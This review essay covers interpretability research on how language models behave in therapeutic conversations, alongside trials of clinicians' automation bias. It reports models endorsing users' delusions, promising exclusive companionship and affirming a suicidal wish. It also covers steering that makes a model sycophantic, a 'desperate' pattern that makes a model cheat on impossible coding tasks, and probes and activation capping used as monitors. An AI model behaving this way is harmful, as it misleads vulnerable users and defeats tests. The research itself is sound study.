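The team then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

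The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models were therefore responding largely to what the user had just written, such as an admission of distress, rather than sliding slowly as the word "drift" suggests. Software that read only the user's messages could recover much of the same signal. Models can also lose a role over time. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

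A model can move far from its assistant persona without giving harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful request, such as one about ransomware, in the second. The model's position on the assistant axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon roles led to more harmful answers. A monitor based on this distance might therefore flag a kind, informal counsellor as well as a dangerous one.

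### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. If h is the activity at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed, the new activity is:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the activity measures 3 along the axis, the formula adds 2 to reach 5, but it leaves a measurement of 7 unchanged. The team set τ near the assistant's typical value and applied the limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

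Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined score on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the reduction was measured on 1,100 prompts unrelated to therapy, which told the model to play a character willing to break the rules. A 60% cut from a starting rate of 80% would still leave 32%. The team seems to have chosen the best setting using the same prompts it used to measure the reduction, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

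The evidence on therapeutic conversations comes from a few replayed exchanges. In one, a user who had come to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was cutting off everyone else. In a third, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged about consciousness and suggested contact with other people, and Llama's replies treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

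These results are encouraging, but the users in the experiments on drift were simulated, and a replay can't show how a person would have answered the new replies. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to handle a crisis. There were also too few cases to show how often capping would spoil a good reply. The three models were not among the most capable even when the paper appeared.

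### Persona vectors

The Assistant axis combines many traits. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues had introduced persona vectors, which isolate one trait at a time, such as sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers need only a description of the trait to begin. They collect the model's activity in answers that show the trait and in answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

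persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Researchers can track how strongly the vector appears as the model writes, or subtract it to suppress the trait. According to Lu and colleagues, Chen's team also detected changes in a model's character after further training and proposed steering during training to prevent them. A vendor that trained a chatbot on warm, supportive conversations could use this method to check whether the training had also made the chatbot more likely to agree with delusions.

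Such a check would have to work on conversations unlike those used to build it, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes may not. Directions built from personas carried over to five new datasets of deceptive text and five of sycophantic text without further training. These results may not extend to psychiatric conversations, because agreeing with a user's opinion of a poem is very different from agreeing that neighbours are sending messages through the wall.

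### Emotion concepts in Claude

Warmth is part of what people want from a supportive chatbot, but it can also make a model agree too readily. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get what they called an emotion vector.

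The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers raised the dose in a message about Tylenol from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, activation of the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user sounded happy. In principle, such a signal could show whether a chatbot has detected a danger that the user hasn't named.

The most relevant experiment used a message from a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. The researchers changed the model's activity by up to a tenth of its usual size:

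| Change | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | Politely suggested coincidence, selective memory and a way to test the belief |
| More "loving" | Called the paintings a gift and endorsed the belief |
| Less "loving" | Rejected the belief more bluntly |
| Less "calm" | Swore, declared a breakdown and demanded an immediate visit to a psychiatrist |

Across a larger set of prompts, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, while reducing them made it harsher. A vendor therefore can't make a chatbot safe just by reducing its warmth. The "loving" vector would also be a poor warning sign by itself, because it rose at the start of the reply in all eight prompts the team used to separate the user's feelings from the model's response, including one about a boring sales report.

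The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, not a lasting mood. The team trained another probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the conversation was about something else. On held-out examples of the team's invented dialogues, the probe picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so a clinic that saw only the dialogue results might have trusted a probe that didn't work.

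The best evidence that a model's internal activity can contain something a reader would miss comes from an experiment on programming tasks. When researchers added the internal pattern for "desperate", the model cheated more often on impossible tasks, sometimes with no visible sign of desperation in its writing. Because the researchers added the pattern themselves, the experiment does not show how often such hidden patterns influence an ordinary conversation about a user's distress.

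Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* describes the experiments as a useful kind of psychiatric monitoring for language models, but says it is debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

### Symptoms that sustain one another

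In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models contain something with the structure of a mental disorder. They started from co-author Denny Borsboom's network theory, in which symptoms keep one another going.

The team chose six symptoms of depression and paired each with an opposite symptom of mania, such as low self-esteem with grandiosity and guilt with lack of remorse. They trained a sparse autoencoder on labelled sentences, adding a penalty for misclassified sentences to make its first 12 features match the 12 symptoms. They applied the method to 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and reported mainly on Qwen3-32B.

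To see whether the features affected one another, the researchers asked each model the same 30 questions about the symptoms 50 times. For each question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. They strengthened one feature during the first 25 rounds only. Other features from the same disorder also became active, and many stayed active afterward. Depression features mostly activated one another, as did mania features, and the links between the two groups were much weaker.

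Steering the model toward a stronger negative-bias feature also led it to make fewer helpful choices in simulated encounters and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant ones. Instructions to answer normally worked less well when several features were active than when only one was. Larger models followed these instructions better overall, but the extra resistance from combined features grew with model size.

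The symptoms could persist after the steering stopped because the next prompt still contained 29 answers written under its influence, and a model that continued in the same manner would keep showing symptoms. The cycle ran through the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a lasting internal state. The sharp division between depression and mania partly reflects the study's design, because the team selected symptoms with clear opposites, whereas real patients can have symptoms of both at once.

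Lee and colleagues accept that the models match patterns in their training text. They argue that a tendency to stay coherent would, alone, make one active symptom harder to correct than several, which is the opposite of what they found in larger models. But low mood, guilt and low self-esteem together may suggest a more recognizable character than guilt alone, and that character might be harder for a model to drop.

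The experiment involved no patients or clinical data. It can't show that Borsboom's theory is true of human depression, since a model could learn the links from people's descriptions of depression even if those descriptions were wrong about the causes. The authors also say their findings are not evidence that models suffer or have mental disorders. The practical concern for a therapeutic chatbot is that a gloomy or grandiose reply stays in the conversation and may make similar replies more likely, although the artificial task did not test this with a user.

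### Depression and suicide risk in text

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to detect symptoms in what people write. They used 51 symptom descriptions from diagnostic manuals, rating scales and a list of outcomes that matter to patients. Two psychiatrists sorted the descriptions into mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. The team then averaged Gemma 3 27B's activity for each group at layer 21, where the groups were easiest to separate, and corrected for the large overlap between the three averages.

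They tested these symptom vectors on 423 new excerpts from a memoir of depression, a handbook and Reddit posts. The median scores were:

| Excerpts about | Mood score | Bodily score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasize that each group has the highest score in its own column. But a clinician assessing one patient would read across a row, and in every row the highest score is for suicidality. A person who wrote only about poor sleep and tiredness could therefore look suicidal. The scores would need calibrating before anyone could interpret them for an individual.

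The sources of the excerpts also differed. All the mood excerpts came from the two books, while 106 of the 141 about suicidality came from Reddit. In a pilot, the activity had separated one source from the others by its bullet points, so the team had another language model rewrite every passage in a standard style. This probably reduced the problem, but some of the difference between the rows may still reflect whether the excerpts came from books or Reddit.

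The team also built a single depression vector by subtracting the average for nine cheerful passages. It ranked a depressive excerpt above a description of a happy moment 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". Zhu and colleagues say the vector is not reliable for single excerpts. Telling despair from happiness is also much easier than telling depression from grief, which is closer to what a psychiatrist needs to do.

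*Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues, 2025) steers a model by changing the activity at one layer. This made the model better at recognizing Reddit posts relevant to depression and at filling in a depression questionnaire from a user's past posts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies autoencoders to models that detect suicidal thoughts. It cautions that a feature may mix several signals, and that a clear separation between topics does not show that the model relies on that separation.

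Research on delusions has so far relied more on the text of conversations than on models' internal workings. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracks delusion-related language in conversations between simulated users and three models, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) follows models through a script in which the AI becomes part of the delusion. Both methods also work on closed systems.

### Comparison with reading the conversation

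McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared probes with language models that read the text, a comparison most of these studies lack. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations to detect signs that an exchange might lead to serious harm, then tested them on real-world data. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation, because they reused activity that the monitored model had already produced. The team suggests using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more computationally intensive check. A vendor with millions of nightly conversations might find that very useful, but the result gives no reason to expect that probes will notice a crisis that a careful reader would miss.

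In *Structured but Silent* (2026), which is not about mental health, probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 83% for a method that only counted words. When the wording was deliberately misleading, accuracy fell to 60% for the probes and 39% for word counting. People in distress often write misleadingly too, by joking about death or insisting that they are fine, so a probe's accuracy on plain statements of despair may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these messages.

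### What a "depression" feature records

Researchers find a depression feature by comparing texts. Its activation can show that a passage resembles those they labelled as depressive, but the writer may not be depressed. A novel, a worried sister's message or a psychiatrist's notes could all activate it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors respond to any character's feelings, including those of people in stories.

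The feature can also fail to activate when a person is depressed. If the woman writes a cheerful message about her daughter's birthday after a night without sleep, the feature may not activate because the message contains no sign of her condition. People who describe depression mainly as pain or tiredness, or who write in a second language, may write differently from the memoirs and Reddit posts used to define the feature. Steering has the same limit, since strengthening the feature makes the model's writing gloomier but doesn't change the woman's mood.

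*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) comes closer to measuring people. The researchers had a model read participants' answers to eight open questions, then trained an autoencoder to predict each participant's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from the model's internal activity. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the result of a questionnaire that takes a few minutes to fill in. To find out whether the activity contains further information, researchers would have to follow patients over time and check whether it predicts relapse or recovery better than the questionnaire and a clinician's reading of the open answers.

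## Trials, surveys and interviews with clinicians

Even a faithful explanation helps the woman in the invented case only if it helps her psychiatrist follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Doctors may like explanations that don't help them tell when the tool is wrong, so asking them what they want can't show whether explanations work.

The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows bad advice, for example by prescribing an ordinary antidepressant despite having noted the two spells of high energy. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, for example by never asking about such spells.

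Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI changes clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

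### A design with four conditions

To learn whether explanations help, researchers need to give clinicians both correct and incorrect advice, each with and without an explanation. These invented figures show why. A "right response" means following correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice.

| | Follow correct advice | Follow incorrect advice | Right responses if the tool is right 80% of the time | Right responses if it is right 60% of the time |
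|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 66% |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 55% | 77% | 69% |
| Informative explanation | 75% | 20% | 76% | 77% |

The persuasive explanation makes psychiatrists 15 percentage points more likely to follow the tool's advice, whether it is good or bad. It does not help them tell good advice from bad, but when the tool is fairly accurate, they do as well overall as psychiatrists who get the informative explanation. A trial that reported only overall accuracy might therefore not show whether an explanation helped psychiatrists judge the advice or only made them more likely to follow it.

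A trial that used only correct advice would favour the persuasive explanation outright. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice, so its result can't show what effect the explanations would have when the algorithm was wrong.

Researchers can also change the explanation while keeping the advice the same. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a team shuffled the reasons attached to recommended insulin doses in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians responded to nonsensical reasons as they did to real ones, they would be reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.

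### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran the experiment most relevant to psychiatry. They recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 short scenarios about people with depression. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 included a recommendation that the researchers had chosen but attributed to a machine learning model. In eight of these, the recommended drug was one that a panel of five specialists had rated among the best for that patient, and in the other four it was one the panel had rated a poor choice.

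The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- none
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- rules of thumb from two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for people who can't sleep

Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug the panel rated best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one. Without advice, they averaged 0.357.

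| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Over all four kinds of explanation, correct advice raised the average to 0.384, a difference that chance could easily produce. Incorrect advice lowered it to 0.299, which chance is unlikely to explain. Jacobs and colleagues express the size of an effect as Cohen's d:

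d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the scores

The drop from 0.357 to 0.299 is small by the usual convention (d = 0.16). The drop is larger for incorrect advice with a list of facts (d = 0.28).

The experiment doesn't establish that the list of facts made bad advice more convincing. When incorrect advice came with the list, the score was significantly lower than with no advice, but only 0.036 lower than when incorrect advice came with no explanation. The 95% ranges for the two incorrect-advice conditions overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 with the list and 0.250 to 0.345 with no explanation). The safer conclusion is that none of the explanations gave clinicians any detectable protection from bad advice.

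The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Accepting all 12 recommendations, including the four bad ones, would have given a score of 0.667. The clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost exactly their score without it. Automation bias was therefore only part of the problem, perhaps the smaller part.

### Explanations drawn on medical images

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a JAMA trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, used deliberately biased models. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part; 226 saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. Participants read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

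Predictions from the ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce this loss. The explanations were images meant to show which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the prediction, so a clinician might at least notice that a model had relied on the wrong part of the image. McCradden and colleagues pointed out that explanations in psychiatry are harder to check in this way.

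Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an image explaining the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant.

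### Trials with language models

A language model can give fluent explanations for its advice, which might make doctors either better at checking the advice or more willing to believe it. The first trials didn't separate these effects. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine, working through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so those with access seem to have left good advice unused, as in the antidepressant experiment.

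In 2025 a team in Pakistan tested whether errors in a language model's advice would impair doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the doctors given the errors scored an average of about 28 points lower on those cases.

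The team attributes the loss to automation bias, but some of it may have occurred because doctors in the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, while the others had it on only three. Even a doctor who recognized and ignored every error would have had less help. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it couldn't show whether the errors made doctors perform worse than they would have unaided. It also didn't compare advice with and without explanations.

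The results still suggest that training doctors to be critical is not enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a further trial with ChatGPT-5.1. The trial would test nudges, which are small prompts or changes in presentation, meant here to get doctors to examine advice more closely when it is less likely to be right.

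### Showing radiologists the model's reasoning

The most direct test of a language model's explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a written description and at least one scan. The first group had no help. The second saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the fourth as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

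The group that saw the reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognize and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for how often the radiologists followed the model give only limited support for that conclusion:

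| What the radiologists saw | Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | Correct diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning, which suggests that reading it did not expose the errors. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty than when it was sound, which is hard to reconcile with careful checking. The reasoning still looks much safer than the list of five, whose readers followed the model's first choice in 80% of the cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

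Doctors who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did better partly because the advice was better. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. These doctors still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison excludes cases in which the model's help made a larger difference. The trial also provides little evidence about how doctors respond to bad reasoning, because GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in only four of the step-by-step cases.

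Other researchers have begun to move away from written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received suggestions while still questioning a simulated patient. That trial, too, found a sign of over-reliance.

No known randomized trial has given psychiatrists advice from a language model, and the result of one is hard to predict. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. Psychiatric diagnoses are hard to check, so automation bias might be worse in psychiatry. But the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment, most of whom worked in psychiatry, disregarded most of the advice they received.

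### What clinicians ask for

Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland about devices that stimulate the brain and adjust themselves to its signals. Nine saw little value in knowing technical details such as the type of algorithm. Only three spontaneously asked for formal explanation tools, such as a ranking of the factors that mattered most. More clinicians wanted to know whether the device was safe, whether it helped patients, and whether its training data included people like their own patients.

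One of the 20 described a case where an explanation had helped. An algorithm had relied on a hormone level, which the data scientist found interesting. The clinician recognized that the hormone merely marked patients taking a medication given only to the very ill, and called the finding "complete nonsense". An expert can catch an error this way if the explanation names something the expert already knows about.

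In *Explainability as fig leaf?*, Starke, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) also report that the 15 experts on machine learning in psychiatry discussed earlier disagreed about the need for explanations. One said that relying on an unexplained prediction was incompatible with a patient's right to self-determination. Another would consider choosing an unexplained model with 90% accuracy over an interpretable one with 70%, and thought explanations were tools for developers that users should not have to deal with.

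The paper's title comes from an expert who accused colleagues of using explainability "as a fig leaf" for poor data. The expert argued that researchers display a few of a model's weights because that is much easier than recruiting representative patients and testing the model on them. Above all, a user needs to know what data the model learned from. This objection is strong because a list of influential symptoms can look equally convincing whether the model learned from 200 patients at one hospital or 20,000 at fifty hospitals.

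Starke and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 800 people judged AI systems in a simulation where a woman was refused a loan because of her sex. Participants trusted systems more when the explanations did little to expose the unfairness. They weren't clinicians, but the result shows that people can trust a system more when its explanation hides a fault.

*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors who treat depression in one US health system. The interviews took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Most of the doctors were cautiously optimistic. They hoped that AI would help them choose drugs and reduce their paperwork, but some feared that less experienced doctors would rely on it too much. They were also unsure who would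 be liable if a doctor overruled a warning of suicide risk and the patient then died. Fear of liability could encourage doctors to follow a tool they disagreed with.

One family doctor liked to show patients a computer's warning because it helped persuade them to have more tests or change medication. This would be useful when the warning was right, but when it was wrong, the doctor's automation bias could spread to the patient.

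### Ratings that don't match decisions

The experiments suggest that clinicians often can't tell which advice and explanations helped them, so hospitals may not be able to find out simply by asking them. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated correct advice 3.52 out of 5 for helpfulness and incorrect advice 3.40. Their confidence in their own decisions was nearly the same with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice. Clinicians were least accurate when incorrect advice came with a list of facts, yet they rated that advice 3.48. This was slightly higher than their rating for the other incorrect advice, but the difference could be due to chance.

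Clinicians who said they knew machine learning well rated the advice more helpful and felt more confident, but they chose less accurately. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it picked the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. The 5% is close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among the 24 drugs that the panel had rated. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card, so some of the self-described experts may have clicked through without reading.

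Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were 9.7 points less accurate than those who saw the model's reasoning, but the two groups rated the model's help as about equally useful.

Clinicians can recognize bad advice when the error is plain. In a Canadian experiment from 2023, 83 psychiatrists, most of them still in training, read notes about four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told some psychiatrists that these came from AI and told the others that another psychiatrist had written them, but the text was identical. On a scale from 1 to 5, the psychiatrists rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and incorrect ones 1.80. One incorrect recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was working, which is an easier mistake to spot than the choice of a second-best antidepressant.

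Correct recommendations also scored higher when the psychiatrists believed a colleague had written them (3.61) than when they believed AI had (3.13). For incorrect recommendations, the scores were 1.86 and 1.75, a difference that chance could explain. A psychiatrist with this preference might reject good advice because they believe AI wrote it.

Faulty summaries left out relevant facts, such as side effects or serious stress in the patient's life. The psychiatrists had the full notes in front of them, yet they rated these summaries 2.95, not far below the 3.60 they gave to good ones. In a busy clinic, a psychiatrist might read only the summary. If it left out the woman's two spells of high energy, the psychiatrist would not learn about them from an explanation of the drug recommendation.

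Some clinicians told Schopp and colleagues that they trusted a system when it agreed with their reasoning or "gut feeling". This is a sensible starting point, since advice that contradicts everything a doctor knows is often wrong. But a tool is most useful when it corrects a doctor's mistake, and a doctor who trusts it only when it agrees will reject the correction. If the tool and the doctor make the same mistake, their agreement will make the doctor more confident in the wrong answer.

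In *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026) call transparent models urgently needed, partly because they could help psychiatrists reconcile their intuition with a model's output. In the same passage, they acknowledge that AI recommendations have not consistently improved clinicians' choice of treatment and may mislead them when wrong. These claims are compatible, but the second is based on measurements of what clinicians did, while trials have not yet confirmed that transparent models help psychiatrists in this way.

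### From written cases to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, which leave out much of what a psychiatrist uses. The woman's psychiatrist can watch how she speaks, call her sister or ask her to come back in a week, and any of these might reveal that the tool was wrong. But interruptions and waiting patients in a busy clinic could make the psychiatrist more likely to accept an answer without examining it.

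Researchers also set how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong a third of the time in the antidepressant experiment, in 12 of 40 mammograms after the opening set, and in half the cases for one group in Pakistan. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that failed so often. A better tool would give clinicians fewer chances to be misled, but after months of good advice they might stop checking it. An hour-long experiment can't measure that effect.

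*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from real care. Doctors saw patients with or without a chatbot's assistance, and the researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes which patients had used it. They did hardly better than chance, which they take as strong evidence that the doctors were not copying the model's assessments. This is reassuring about the simplest kind of over-reliance, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or if its assessments had mostly matched what they would have concluded on their own.

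The psychiatric experiments can't show whether explanations help patients recover, because the patients were invented. A "wrong" choice in the antidepressant experiment was one that five specialists rated poorly, but some real patients might have recovered on it. Measuring recovery directly would take a far larger study. If 40% of patients recovered when their psychiatrists saw the tool's advice alone, and adding explanations raised this to 45%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance.

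## Case reports, records and legal requirements for systems in use

Someone who relies on a chatbot at home often has only its words to go on, and may interpret them in a way most readers would not.

### Replies that suit most readers

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, imagine a patient with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a cartel is after them and asks what to do. The model interprets the message as most people would mean it and suggests calling the police or going into hiding. That advice would be sensible if a cartel were really chasing the patient, but here it reinforces a delusion, even though the patient may be quite satisfied with it.

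Garcia and colleagues call this the problem of atypicality. A reply is typical of a model if it represents what the model tends to produce, and an interpretation is typical of a population if most of its members would read the words that way. Most users interpret a typical reply in the typical way, but psychosis, intoxication or severe anxiety can lead a user to read it differently. For example, most readers would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but a person prone to paranoia may read it as a threat.

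Knowing how the model computed its reply would not prevent that misreading, which comes from how this reader interprets clear words.

A model that could recognize a delusion would still have to decide how to respond. Garcia and colleagues describe a patient who believes that aliens have chosen them for a mission. When trust is fragile, a psychiatrist might acknowledge how important the belief feels to the patient without endorsing it. If the patient trusts the psychiatrist, the psychiatrist might gently test the belief, or might change the subject if the delusion has little to do with the treatment. Clinicians generally avoid playing along with the delusion. The right choice depends on the patient's state at that moment, which a psychiatrist judges partly from facial expression and posture.

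A vendor could train the model further on conversations with psychiatric patients. Garcia and colleagues expect this to help with well-studied conditions, but not with every patient's circumstances. In their example, a patient with severe anxiety and occasional paranoid thoughts is running out of medication when snow closes the only nearby shop. The patient's partner, who usually calms them, is stranded at work. A model given only the diagnosis might suggest waiting out the storm or calling the partner, and either suggestion could make the patient feel more alone. A person in crisis may be unable to answer questions from the model. Constant tracking of the patient's location and phone use would provide more information, but it would reduce their privacy and could frighten someone who already feels watched.

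Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2024), an earlier post by Garcia, Chua and Brah, points out that a low temperature makes the model favour the usual reply even more consistently, while a high one makes its advice erratic for everybody.

Garcia and colleagues did not test any model, and their cartel reply may be out of date. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the user's belief in prophetic paintings. Training can evidently move a model away from the reply an ordinary reader would expect.

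But a sceptical reply also harms some people. Suppose 1,000 people send the cartel message and 900 of them are deluded. A chatbot that always questions the belief fails the 100 who are in real danger, and one that always recommends hiding may harm the other 900. To do better, it has to find out whether the person writing is in real danger. The general argument therefore holds even if today's models handle the original example well.

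### What published cases show

*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a review by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues of cases in which chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis. Users often began with everyday tasks such as spreadsheets, came to trust the chatbot, and then turned to personal or philosophical questions. Some had first asked for help with a marriage or a breakup. One woman stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she "wasn't actually schizophrenic".

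Reviews of this kind have relied heavily on press reports, and newspapers have little reason to cover people whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea. The pattern in these reviews is worth knowing about, but the reviews can't establish how common it is. Many people also start by asking a chatbot for help with spreadsheets and later discuss their marriages with it without becoming ill.

In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a case for which they had the patient's chat logs. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot at first expressed some doubt, but later encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She improved in hospital on antipsychotic medication. The delusions returned some months later,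 after she had stopped the antipsychotic, slept badly and gone back to using a chatbot.

A complete transcript shows who raised an idea first, whether the chatbot questioned it, and whether the chatbot suggested contacting a doctor or a friend. A psychiatrist can check all of this without knowing how the model works.

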